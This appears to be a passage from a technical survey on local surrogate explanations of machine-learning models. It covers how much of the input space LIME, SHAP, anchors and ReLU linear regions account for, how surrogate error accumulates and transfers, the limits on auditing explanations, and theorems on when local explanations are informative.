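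Gaudel and colleagues compared S-LIME and LIME, each at its best width. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, S-LIME's surrogates accounted for 84% of the variation in the output on average, and LIME's for 55%. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, the figures were 79% and 31%. S-LIME had little or no advantage on random forests, whose output is flat almost everywhere.

For smooth models, S-LIME did best in very small neighbourhoods, so its higher fidelity came with low coverage. The best neighbourhood width also depended on the input, and was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02 for three time series classified by the same deep network. At 0.0001, every part of a copy differs from the original by at most one part in ten thousand, and probably no other series in the dataset is that similar.

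MASALA (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) divides each feature into ranges where the model's predictions follow a roughly straight line. It then fits the surrogate for x to the data points that share x's range in every feature, so it needs no kernel width.

On a model predicting the remaining life of aircraft engines, MASALA's average error was 35.9, compared with 60.5 for the best setting of the two competing methods, one of which was LIME. On a model of air temperature at Heathrow, MASALA's error was 0.50 degrees, while LIME's error with its narrowest kernel was essentially zero. But Anwar and colleagues measured these errors only at the explained inputs, where even a constant surrogate can have zero error, so the results don't show that the surrogates fit their regions.

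MASALA requires each range to contain enough data, but the region where many ranges overlap can still contain very few observations. If the nine weather features were independent and each had three equally common ranges, a region would contain one in 19,683 observations on average, or about one observation in this dataset of 19,138. Real weather features are correlated, so many regions will contain more than that.

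### Counting the surrogates

The number of surrogates needed to cover the whole input space depends on the allowed error. For x₁·x₂ and a maximum error of 0.01, the tangent plane's error of at most r² gives

r² = 0.01, so r = 0.1

Each box is 0.2 wide and the square is 2 wide, so 10 × 10 = 100 surrogates tile the square.

Now take a sum of five such products in ten dimensions:

f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀

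The tangent plane's error is the sum of five leftover terms, each at most r². The same tolerance therefore requires

5r² = 0.01, so r = √0.002 ≈ 0.045

A box of half-width r covers a share r of each dimension, and so a share r¹⁰ = 0.002⁵ of the whole space. The number of boxes is at least

1 / 0.002⁵ = 500⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹³

Someone who read one surrogate per second would need about a million years.

If a root-mean-square error of 0.01 within each box is acceptable, the count falls to about 2 billion, which is still too many. Knowing the structure of f reduces the count far more. Someone who knew that f splits into five separate pairs could cover each pair's square with about 500 boxes, or 2,500 in all, but nobody could learn that structure from a single surrogate.

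### Three concentric spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that coverage can be exponentially small even for a simple classifier. Their data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third on each. The middle sphere has radius 1, and the other two are slightly smaller and slightly larger. The classifier outputs −1 on the middle sphere and +1 on the other two.

Take any point on the outer sphere, and explain it with a linear classifier that applies inside a ball around the point. The theorem states that at least one of two things must be true:

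- the explanation gives the wrong label to at least 1/6 of the data in the ball
- the ball covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data.

For d = 5, the limit on coverage is 1/81, or about 1.2%. For d = 20, it is 3⁻¹⁹, which is less than one point in a billion.

A large ball contains parts of all three spheres, so the −1 layer lies between two +1 layers and a flat boundary can't separate it from both. A small enough ball contains only part of the outer sphere, where a constant prediction is correct. But the share of a sphere that lies within a fixed angle of a given point shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows.

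Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg chose the gaps between the spheres separately for each dimension, and real data need not look like this. The example also has a very short global description, because the label depends only on the distance from the centre. Low coverage can therefore mean that linear surrogates are wrong for f, rather than that f is hard to understand.

### Networks made of linear pieces

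Exact linear surrogates exist for ReLU networks, a common type of neural network. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is a linear function of its input. For example, two units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is x when x is positive and −x when x is negative. The on/off patterns divide the input space into convex regions, and within each region a single linear surrogate matches the network exactly.

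Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, extracted these surrogates from trained networks and counted the regions that contained training data. Most of their networks had 160 hidden units, and the one for house prices had 40.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Regions containing them | Rows per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
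| Simulated rings | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 3.0 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| FICO credit data | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

On the credit data, each surrogate was perfectly faithful but covered only about 0.013% of the training rows on average. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image, even in simple networks.

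These counts leave out every region that contains no data point. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AffineLens* that sampling can miss small regions, especially near the boundary between two classes, where a small change to the input alters the decision. Their program lists every region within a bounded part of the input space by moving from each region to its neighbours.

However, a network's behaviour can be less varied than its number of regions suggests, because different regions may have nearly the same linear function. Sattelberg and colleagues grouped similar functions and replaced each one with its group's average. When they kept ten functions for each of the ten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 96.6% for one large network, Inception, but from 98.9% to 81.7% for another, ResNet. With one function per digit, Inception did no better than chance.

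The ten averaged functions simplify the network less than they appear to. To decide which one to use for a test image, Sattelberg and colleagues first computed the original network's linear function at that image, so someone with only the averaged functions would not know which to apply.

### Where the data lie

One objection to these large numbers is that real data occupy only a small part of the input space, so most of the 3 × 10¹³ boxes would be empty. If the other four pairs in the ten-dimensional example always matched the first, the data would lie on a two-dimensional sheet where f equals 5x₁x₂, and about 500 surrogates would be enough.

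The best evidence for this reply comes from Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*. They generate hundreds of local surrogates and select a small set S that covers as much of the data as possible, where

C(S) = the share of data points for which at least one surrogate in S has an error of at most ε

On many problems, as few as five surrogates could imitate the model faithfully.

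However, this measure counts the best surrogate for each data point, and identifying the best one requires knowing the model's output. If ε is 0.2, the five constants −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 have full coverage of x₁·x₂, because one of them is always within ε of the product. The surrogates that Seppäläinen and colleagues select are much more informative than constants, but a reader with a new input still needs a way to choose among them.

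Sudjianto and colleagues also merged their thousands of regions into a few. On the credit data, one or two linear models predicted new cases as well as the network did. But they refitted the merged models to the real outcomes, not to the network's outputs, so the result is good evidence that the credit problem is nearly linear and weaker evidence that the network's own function is.

Even when the data occupy a small volume, covering them can take many surrogates. In the concentric-spheres example, the data have zero volume, but coverage still shrinks exponentially as d grows, because a sphere in d-dimensional space is itself (d − 1)-dimensional. A few surrogates suffice when the data vary in only a few independent directions and the model is close to linear along them. Handwritten digits may be such a case. Sattelberg and colleagues warn that MNIST is a relatively simple, nearly linear dataset,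 so their results may not carry over to networks trained on harder problems.

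## How error accumulates across inputs

Even when a set of surrogates covers all the data, some may be inaccurate, and a reader may apply an accurate one to an input where it doesn't hold. Both problems grow with the number of surrogates, and an average score can hide them.

### Averages, bad surrogates and the chance of any failure

Suppose a bank explains 1,000 loan decisions, and each explanation comes with a region R_x in which its surrogate should match the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the local loss as the share of the data in that region on which the two disagree:

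L(x) = Pr[g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ R_x]

An average local loss of 0.5% could mean that every surrogate is wrong on 0.5% of its region. It could also mean that 990 surrogates are perfect and the other ten are wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. To separate these cases, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg choose a threshold γ and count the explanations that reach it. They call the result the explainability loss:

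L_γ = Pr[L(x) ≥ γ], with x drawn from the data

With γ = 10%, L_γ is zero if the errors are spread evenly and 1% if ten surrogates make all of them.

Someone who wants to combine many surrogates into one account of the model may need every one of them to be good. If each surrogate fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N fails is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 1% and N = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reducing it to 5% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 5,850.

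Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because surrogates fitted near the same sharp bend in the model tend to fail together. On average, three of the 300 will still be bad, but the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 1% if all 300 always failed together. How much a few failures matter depends on the claim. Three bad surrogates hardly affect the claim that a higher income helps most applicants, but any one of them could hide an exception to the claim that a higher income never hurts.

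The average is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, give a bound for the case where every new input gets its own freshly fitted linear surrogate. If the n tested inputs are a random sample independent of the model's training, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error over all inputs ≤ average error over the n inputs + C · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

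where C is a limit on how much the model's output varies within any neighbourhood. For C = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the last term is 0.039, however many features there are.

Plumb and colleagues also measured such averages for neural networks trained on standard regression datasets, with outcomes rescaled to a variance of 1. In small neighbourhoods, LIME's mean squared error was 0.14 on house prices and 0.11 on music data. Training the networks with a penalty for being hard to approximate reduced these errors to 0.057 and 0.066. But a few houses could still have very bad explanations when the average error is 0.057.

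### Using a surrogate somewhere else

Transfer error is the error made when a surrogate fitted at one input x is used at another input x′:

T(x, x′) = (g_x(x′) − f(x′))²

For f = x₁·x₂, the surrogate fitted at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25. At (−0.5, −0.5) it predicts −0.75, while the model gives 0.25, so the transfer error is 1. Always predicting the average output, zero, would give an error of only 0.25 at that point.

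This example is not unusually bad. The surrogate's error is always u·v, where u and v are the distances moved in x₁ and x₂. If x and x′ are both random points in the square, u² and v² each average 2/3, so the mean transfer error is 4/9. Always predicting zero has a mean squared error of 1/9, so a surrogate from a random input has four times as much error on average, even though it is the best linear fit in its own neighbourhood.

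The error depends on the direction of the move as well as its distance. At (−0.5, 0.5), the surrogate from (0.5, 0.5) predicts −0.25, which is exactly right, because only x₁ has changed. After a move of the same length along the diagonal towards (−0.5, −0.5), its prediction is off by 0.5.

*Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) applies explanations to neighbouring test points and scores them with a measure called generalized infidelity. This measure can reveal overfitting that a score at the explained input misses. In one comparison in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), a variant of LIME called MeLIME fitted the explained images better than the paper's own method, but its advantage was much smaller on neighbouring images.

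### Testing every surrogate at every input

To measure transfer error across a dataset, one can test every surrogate at every input and arrange the results in a matrix. Seppäläinen and colleagues built such a matrix to choose their small sets of surrogates. Its entry in row i and column j is the loss of surrogate g_i at input x_j. For four inputs to x₁·x₂, the sizes of the misses are:

| Surrogate fitted at | at (0.5, 0.5) | at (0.6, 0.4) | at (−0.5, 0.5) | at (−0.5, −0.5) |
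|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal show only that each surrogate matches the model at its own input. Each row shows where one surrogate works, and each column shows how well the different surrogates would perform at one input.

The next step is to group the entries by the distance between the two inputs and plot the average and worst error in each group. The average shows how quickly the surrogates lose accuracy with distance, and the worst error reveals directions in which they fail badly, like the diagonal above. Even 1,000 inputs require little compute, since they take only 1,000 runs of the model and a million evaluations of simple formulas. Seppäläinen and colleagues report the start of such a curve, the average error at each input's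 five nearest neighbours, under the name "instability".

They also tested how well surrogates transfer to new data by applying to each new input the surrogate assigned to its nearest training input. On several datasets, a set of five surrogates did as well as or better than the full set of 500 on new inputs, so many of the 500 were redundant.

Local surrogates transferred less well on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. A single linear model for everyone had a lower average error on new people than the full set of local surrogates. The local surrogates did better on the data used to fit them, and the single model was accurate enough for only about 60% of people. The surrogates evidently lost much of their advantage when each was applied to the nearest new person.

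### From explained inputs to new ones

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) examines when surrogates that fit the available data also fit new data nearby. It considers this question for methods such as MAPLE, which fit all their surrogates to the same limited set of real inputs. LIME doesn't face the question in the same form, because it can generate as many perturbed copies of an input as it needs.

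Their measure, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), is an average transfer error from nearby surrogates:

MNF = E[(f(x) − g_x′(x))²], with x drawn from the data and x′ from a neighbourhood of x

The ordinary neighbourhood score tests a surrogate at perturbed inputs, which may be unrealistic. MNF instead perturbs the point where the surrogate is fitted and tests the surrogate only at real inputs.

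Whether a surrogate is fitted to noise or to real inputs matters when the model behaves differently away from the data. For example, if f = x₁ − 3x₁x₂² and x₂ is zero for every real input, then f equals x₁ on real data. A linear surrogate fitted to standard Gaussian noise around the origin gives x₁ a slope of 1 − 3 = −2, which has the wrong sign for every real input. A surrogate fitted to real inputs has the correct slope of 1.

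But real data can't separate features that always vary together. If a third feature, x₃, always equals x₁, then x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ all have a perfect MNF, although the model uses only x₁. MNF is therefore better suited to checking predictions on realistic inputs than to finding which features the model uses.

How well the surrogates generalize depends partly on how much their neighbourhoods overlap. Li and colleagues measure this with the disjointedness factor:

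ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) · Σ p_i(x′)² ) dx′

where m is the number of inputs and p_i is the probability density of the neighbourhood around the i-th input. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ = 1, and if none of them overlap, ρ = √m.

Li and colleagues also work out a simple intermediate case. If the neighbourhoods are uniform and evenly spread, and each covers a share q of the data, then ρ = 1/√q. For example, boxes that each cover 1% of the square give ρ = 10. It would take 100 such boxes, or ρ², to tile the square, so ρ² acts as an effective number of separate surrogates.

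The flexibility of the surrogates matters too. Li and colleagues measure it by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of functions can fit pure noise. Give each of the m inputs a random label σ_i of +1 or −1, find the function h in the family that best matches the labels, and average its score over many random labellings:

R = E[ max over h of (1/m) · Σ σ_i · h(x_i) ]

A single fixed function has a complexity of zero. A family of functions that take only the values +1 and −1, and can reproduce any labelling of the sample, has a complexity of 1, so its fit to the sample is no evidence about new inputs. The constant functions between −1 and 1 have a complexity of about 0.008 with 10,000 inputs. For linear functions with bounded weights and inputs, complexity typically shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of inputs.

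The bound combines the two quantities. If outputs lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

MNF on new inputs ≤ MNF on the fitted inputs + 8B · ρ · R · ln m + √(ln(1/δ) / m)

Suppose m = 10,000 and R = 1/100. If no neighbourhoods overlap, ρ = 100 and ρ·R = 1. More data doesn't reduce this product, because ρ grows as fast as R shrinks. With B = 1, the middle term is about 74, but the squared error can never exceed 4, so the bound is vacuous. This is expected, because each neighbourhood contains only one fitted input and the sample provides no evidence about the rest of it.

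The bound is weak even under good conditions because its constants are large. With complete overlap, the middle term is still 0.74, and it rises to 7.4 when each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data. The theorem is more useful for explaining why overlap matters than for certifying a particular set of explanations.

Li and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in practice. They trained neural networks on several regression datasets, fitted linear surrogates to half of the held-out data, and tested the surrogates on the other half. At suitable neighbourhood widths, ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2, without a sharp rise in error. At that rate, ten times as much data halves the middle term, ignoring the logarithm.

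The error on the fitted inputs rose steadily as the neighbourhoods widened, but the error on new inputs always fell over some range of widths. On most datasets, the gap between the two errors also narrowed. The narrowest surrogates therefore had the lowest error on the inputs used to fit them, but not on new inputs.

These datasets had relatively few features. For images and other high-dimensional data, Li and colleagues warn that practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap. The bound also covers only the average error, so it doesn't limit the error of any particular surrogate.

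A related theorem in the same paper does support a claim about the whole model, bounding its average error on new data in terms of its training error, the MNF and a similar complexity term. If simple surrogates remain accurate over wide, overlapping neighbourhoods, the model can't have merely memorised its training data.

### Checking explanations from outside

A company that has to explain its decisions may prefer explanations that make it look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether an outsider could detect this. Their auditor receives n random inputs, with the model's decision and the explanation for each, including the explanation's region, but can't run the model on other inputs. The auditor must estimate L_γ, with a tolerance of ε₁ on the threshold and ε₂ on the share.

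The auditor can judge a surrogate only by the other inputs that fall in its region. If the region covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of including anyone else from it.

The lower bound turns this into a theorem. It applies to every auditing strategy and to almost any data distribution with at least one continuous feature. For any small locality Λ (the smallest coverage of any explanation), there is a classifier and a set of explanations that the auditor will misjudge with probability at least 1/3 if

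n ≤ 1 / (2592 · Λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances. For small ε, the required sample is therefore roughly proportional to 1/Λ. The explanations in the proof are very simple, each consisting of a box with one constant prediction, as in Anchors.

In the concentric-spheres example, a reasonably accurate linear explanation covers at most 3⁻¹⁹ of the data in 20 dimensions. When explanations are that local and the tolerances are 0.01, 84,000 explained decisions are not enough to check them. In 50 dimensions the limit is 3⁻⁴⁹, and even 10¹⁸ explained decisions are not enough. These are worst cases, and a particular company's explanations could be easier to check.

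Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also describe an auditor that succeeds with enough data. It divides the inputs into two groups and uses one group to check the explanations of the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(Λ · γ² · ε₁²)

which also grows in proportion to 1/Λ.

Suppose every explanation covers at least 1% of a bank's applicants, and the auditor sets the threshold for a bad surrogate at a local loss of 20%. The auditor must reliably tell losses below 15% from losses above 25% (ε₁ = 0.25), and estimate the share of bad surrogates to within 10 percentage points (ε₂ = 0.1) with 95% confidence. The proof requires about 2,100 inputs in each region. A sample of 210,000 would put that many in a region of the minimum size on average, but the guarantee must hold for nearly all regions at once, which requires 3.7 million. At a locality of 3⁻¹⁹ instead of 1%, it requires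 about 42 trillion.

Because locality is a minimum, one tiny region can make it very small even if all the others are large. Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Averages*, offer a measure less sensitive to such exceptions. They study how to estimate the average yes/no label in each input's neighbourhood, which is what the auditor of an Anchors explanation has to do. The amount of data needed depends on how many inputs one can pick so that none lies in another's neighbourhood.

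If at most 100 inputs can be picked in this way, no more than 2% of the data can have neighbourhoods that cover 0.01% or less, so a few tiny regions barely worsen the average. When there are many small, separate regions, as is likely in high dimensions, many inputs can be picked and auditing remains hard.

An auditor with access to the model is not subject to the lower bound, because they can generate inputs inside a region and run the model on them. Testing 185 randomly generated inputs is enough to estimate a surrogate's error rate on such inputs to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) uses this access to look for the largest box around an input in which an explanation stays accurate enough to reuse. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude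 that users who pool their decisions can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy in such settings, but that a third party with more access to the model might be able to.

Generated inputs may not resemble the real data in the region. Bressan and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the model completely may be unable to learn the neighbourhood averages from any fixed number of samples. If the model accepts some kinds of applicants in a region and refuses others, the acceptance rate depends on how common each kind is, which an auditor can't learn from the model alone.

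### Same explanation, same prediction

SHAP doesn't specify a region, so an auditor can't use this procedure on it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose a test that requires only predictions and explanations. If an image classifier explains one prediction of "savannah" by "contains a zebra", it should also predict "savannah" for the other images to which it gives that explanation. Writing e(x) for the explanation of x, they define its consistency as

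Pr[f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x)], with x′ drawn from the data

and average this over all inputs. *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on explaining estimates of treatment effects, later adopted it as a measure of faithfulness.

Two inputs with the same SHAP values must have the same prediction, because the values add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline. LIME doesn't guarantee this, because two inputs may look identical in its simplified on/off description and still receive different predictions.

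To estimate consistency from a sample, Dasgupta and colleagues compare each input with the others that have the same explanation. An input whose explanation is unique in the sample scores zero, so the estimate can be far too low when explanations rarely repeat. They showed this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, where the true consistency is 1. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. If all the leaves were equally common, about 12% of those samples would be alone in their leaf, which would lower the estimate by about that much.

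SHAP values are usually unique to each input, so SHAP's estimated consistency was between 0 and 0.03 on six datasets, although its true consistency is 1. Coarsely rounding the values raised the estimate to 0.95 on the Adult dataset, but that figure describes only the rounded explanations. On a chess dataset, the estimate stayed at zero even after rounding.

When every explanation is unique, no estimator can reliably determine consistency from a finite sample. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give the same explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. The tangent-plane surrogates of x₁·x₂ have this problem because every input has a different surrogate.

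Consistency also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different proportions of high earners and compared four explainers on each. Anchors was the most consistent in one group (0.934) and rounded SHAP in the other (0.885).

Even perfect consistency doesn't show how the model responds to changes in the input. For x₁·x₂, SHAP gives the inputs (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.5) the same explanation. They pass the consistency test, even though raising x₁ increases the output for the first and decreases it for the second.

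## How much a local explanation rules out about the rest of the model

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.4, and the bank explains the score. Many other models would also give this applicant 0.4. The applicant learns something about the bank's model from the explanation only if some of those other models would have led to a different explanation.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (first circulated as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther and colleagues build a definition on this idea and use it to argue that most explanations in current use reveal nothing about a complex model beyond the prediction itself.

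### The models that remain possible

Let H be the class of functions that f might be, given what the reader knows before asking for an explanation. The prediction f(x) lets the reader discard every function with a different output at x, which leaves

H_predict = {h in H : h(x) = f(x)}

The explanation E(f, x) may then let the reader discard more:

H_explain = {h in H : h(x) = f(x) and E(h, x) = E(f, x)}

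Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if H_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than H_predict, meaning that H_explain is worse at fitting random labels on n random points.

They require lower complexity because an explanation can exclude a few functions without telling the reader anything useful. Suppose the reader knows that f is a decision tree with at most three levels, and the explanation is the gradient. A tree's output is flat except at its boundaries, so the gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a boundary exactly at x, but shifting that boundary very slightly gives a tree that is still possible and has the same output at all n points.

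How much a local explanation rules out depends heavily on H, the set of functions the reader considers possible. If the reader knows that f is linear, its value and gradient at one input determine it. But if the reader already knows that every function in H has the gradient (1, 1, …, 1), the gradient adds nothing.

The argument against current explanations has three premises:

- An explanation informs a reader about the model only if it lowers the complexity of the class of functions that the model could be.
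- When that class is very large, standard explanations don't lower its complexity.
- A reader without any assurance that the model is simple has to allow for a very large class.

Such a reader therefore learns nothing about the model from the explanation. The premise about large classes rests on theorems. The other two premises are judgements about what counts as information and what readers can take for granted, and most objections concern these premises.

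### Why a gradient leaves so much open

Suppose H is the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. We draw n random points, give them random labels, and let h be any function in H_predict. With probability 1, none of the points is exactly x, so some ball of radius ε around x contains none of them. We can then build a function that equals f within ε/2 of x, equals h outside the ball, and passes smoothly from one to the other in between.

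The new function has the same value and gradient as f at x, so it belongs to H_explain. It also equals h at all n points, so it fits their labels as well as h does. Such a function exists for every h in H_predict, so H_explain fits random labels as well as H_predict does, and the gradient is uninformative.

For example, x₁·x₂ has value 0.4 and gradient (0.5, 0.8) at (0.8, 0.5). A function that equals x₁·x₂ at every point within 0.001 of (0.8, 0.5) and outputs −1 almost everywhere else has the same value and gradient there. The explanation doesn't rule out such a function, although no one would expect training to produce it.

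A less contrived case is a function that is nearly linear but has small ripples, such as

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never strays more than 0.01 from the line y = x, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. At some inputs, the gradient is therefore steeply negative even though the output rises with x overall. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for a class of such functions. They expect the same of gradients averaged over very small neighbourhoods, which is what C-LIME estimates. Averaging more widely can help. In this example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would remove the ripples almost completely and give a slope of about 1.

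### Explanations that use more of the input space

SHAP looks less vulnerable, because it uses the model's outputs far from x. With two features, and with unknown features filled in from their overall distribution, the SHAP value of the first is

φ₁ = ½ · [ f(x₁, x₂) − E f(X₁, x₂) + E f(x₁, X₂) − E f(X₁, X₂) ]

The SHAP values at (0.8, 0.5) depend only on f along the lines x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, and on the average of f over all inputs. Random points almost never fall exactly on those lines. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put a tiny leaf around each of n such points, give each leaf any label, and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the average. The SHAP values don't change, so SHAP is uninformative over trees of unlimited depth.

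The same holds for sums of one-feature trees, even though SHAP works best on them. For such a sum, each SHAP value is that feature's term at x minus the term's average. In *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman reports a talk in which von Luxburg used models of this kind to make an earlier version of the argument. Extensions of SHAP that include interactions can recover a function in full, but only if they include interactions among as many features as the largest interaction in the model. With 30 features, there are 435 possible pairs. Von Luxburg argued that the guarantees hold for models simple enough not to need explaining. The result for one-feature trees goes further, because it applies even without interactions.

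How much an anchor rules out depends on whether its rule has exceptions. If the rule has a precision of 0.99, a deep tree can give any labels to n points inside the region, using leaves small enough to keep the precision at 0.99. If the precision is exactly 1, the reader can exclude every function that gives a different label to a noticeable share of the region, so the anchor is informative for any class that contains such functions.

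Counterfactual explanations, which name a changed input that would have received a different decision, also vary in how much they rule out. If the bank names the closest such input, every input closer to the applicant's must receive the same decision as the applicant. In practice, algorithms search for a nearby input with a different decision and don't guarantee that it is the closest. Without that guarantee, the reader learns the decision at only one more input, and a flexible class of models can fit that decision along with any decisions at other inputs.

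### What makes explanations informative again

| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | gradient and curvature are bounded |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | it covers a positive share of the data |
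| Some input with another decision | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Closest input with another decision | – | f is any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth |

For gradients, a limit on steepness alone isn't enough, because a function can turn sharply without ever being steep. Its slope could be 1 within 0.001 of x and −1 just beyond. A bound on curvature prevents this by limiting how fast the gradient changes:

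‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β · ‖x − y‖

Adding up the largest possible change in the gradient along the line from x to y gives

|f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·(y − x)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖y − x‖²

For x₁·x₂, β is 1, and the gradient's length on the square is at most √2. A reader who knows both limits and the prediction at (0.8, 0.5), which is 0.4, can conclude that the output at a distance t from that point differs from 0.4 by at most √2·t. If the reader also knows the gradient there, the output must lie within t²/2 of the tangent plane.

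| Distance from x | Uncertainty from the prediction | Uncertainty with the gradient as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.14 | ±0.005 |
| 0.5 | ±0.71 | ±0.125 |
| 1 | ±1.41 | ±0.5 |

Close to x, the gradient rules out many possible outputs. At the far corner, (−1, −1), the tangent plane gives −1.7, and the bound allows anything from −4.4 to just over 1. Outputs on the square only range from −1 to 1, so the gradient rules out none of them there.

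The useful distance shrinks as β grows. The gradient determines the output to within 0.1 up to a distance of √(0.2/β), which is 0.45 for β = 1 and 0.045 for β = 100. With ten features, that tenfold drop in distance reduces the volume of the region by a factor of ten billion. Moving along the gradient is guaranteed to increase the output only up to a distance of 2‖∇f(x)‖/β, which is 0.019 for a gradient of the same length and β = 100.

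The gradient formally counts as informative for every finite β, even if it provides very little information. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information the gradient provides, and they leave open which values of β are low enough to be useful. They also cite work that built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so a model with a low β isn't necessarily trivial.

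Another solution is to leave the class large and attach a guarantee to the explanation. For example, the provider could certify that the gradient changes at a rate of at most δ within a radius r of x. The calculation above then applies inside that ball, with δ in place of β. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is informative over all differentiable functions with bounded gradients.

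### Whether useful explanations imply a simple model

Günther and colleagues present their results as a first formal proof of a conjecture that useful local explanations can't exist for arbitrarily complex functions. The conjecture implies that a model with a useful explanation at every input must be simple. Li and colleagues had already linked local explanations to model simplicity in their bound on a model's error on new data.

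With one feature and a yes/no output, a version of the conjecture is easy to prove. Suppose every input has an anchor without exceptions that covers at least 1% of the data. Each stretch of inputs with the same output must then contain at least 1% of the data, so there are at most 100 stretches and the output changes at most 99 times. This limit depends on the minimum size of the regions the anchors cover. If anchors can be arbitrarily small, the output can change any number of times, even though every anchor is still informative.

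The theorems are about classes of functions, not individual functions. The gradient of a straight line is uninformative if the reader can't rule out rippled alternatives, while an anchor for a very jagged function is informative wherever the function is constant over some stretch. So "simple", in the paper's later title, has to describe both the model and what the reader knows about it.

### Attributions that do no better than guessing

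Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask a narrower question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). A user wants to know how the model responds to changes near x, for example whether a higher income would raise the score, or whether the model ignores a feature it shouldn't use. The user has to choose between two answers using only the attributions at x.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline. It is linear if, when f is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

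Call the user's sensitivity the chance of answering "yes" when the true answer is yes, and the specificity the chance of answering "no" when it is no, each for the least favourable model. Then for any way of reading the attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and randomly answers "yes" 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which reaches this limit.

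One feature is enough to see why. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, and compare two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1 + 3x when x is negative, and 1 − x otherwise.

The models f and g both average zero and both output 0.5 at x = 0.5, so they have the same SHAP value there, 0.5. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. Any rule that a user applies to the SHAP value has the same chance of answering "it rises" for both models, so each gain in sensitivity on f is an equal loss in specificity on g. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if it starts from x = −0.5, where both models output −0.5.

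Running each model once more, at x = 0.6, is enough to tell them apart, because f gives 0.6 and g gives 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise advise users to define the question first and then query the model directly, and they prove that repeated queries succeed if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. They also show that the plain gradient gives the right answer for very small changes. In this example, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g. SHAP fails at this local task because it takes in the model's behaviour far from the input, where f and g differ in a way that makes their averages equal.

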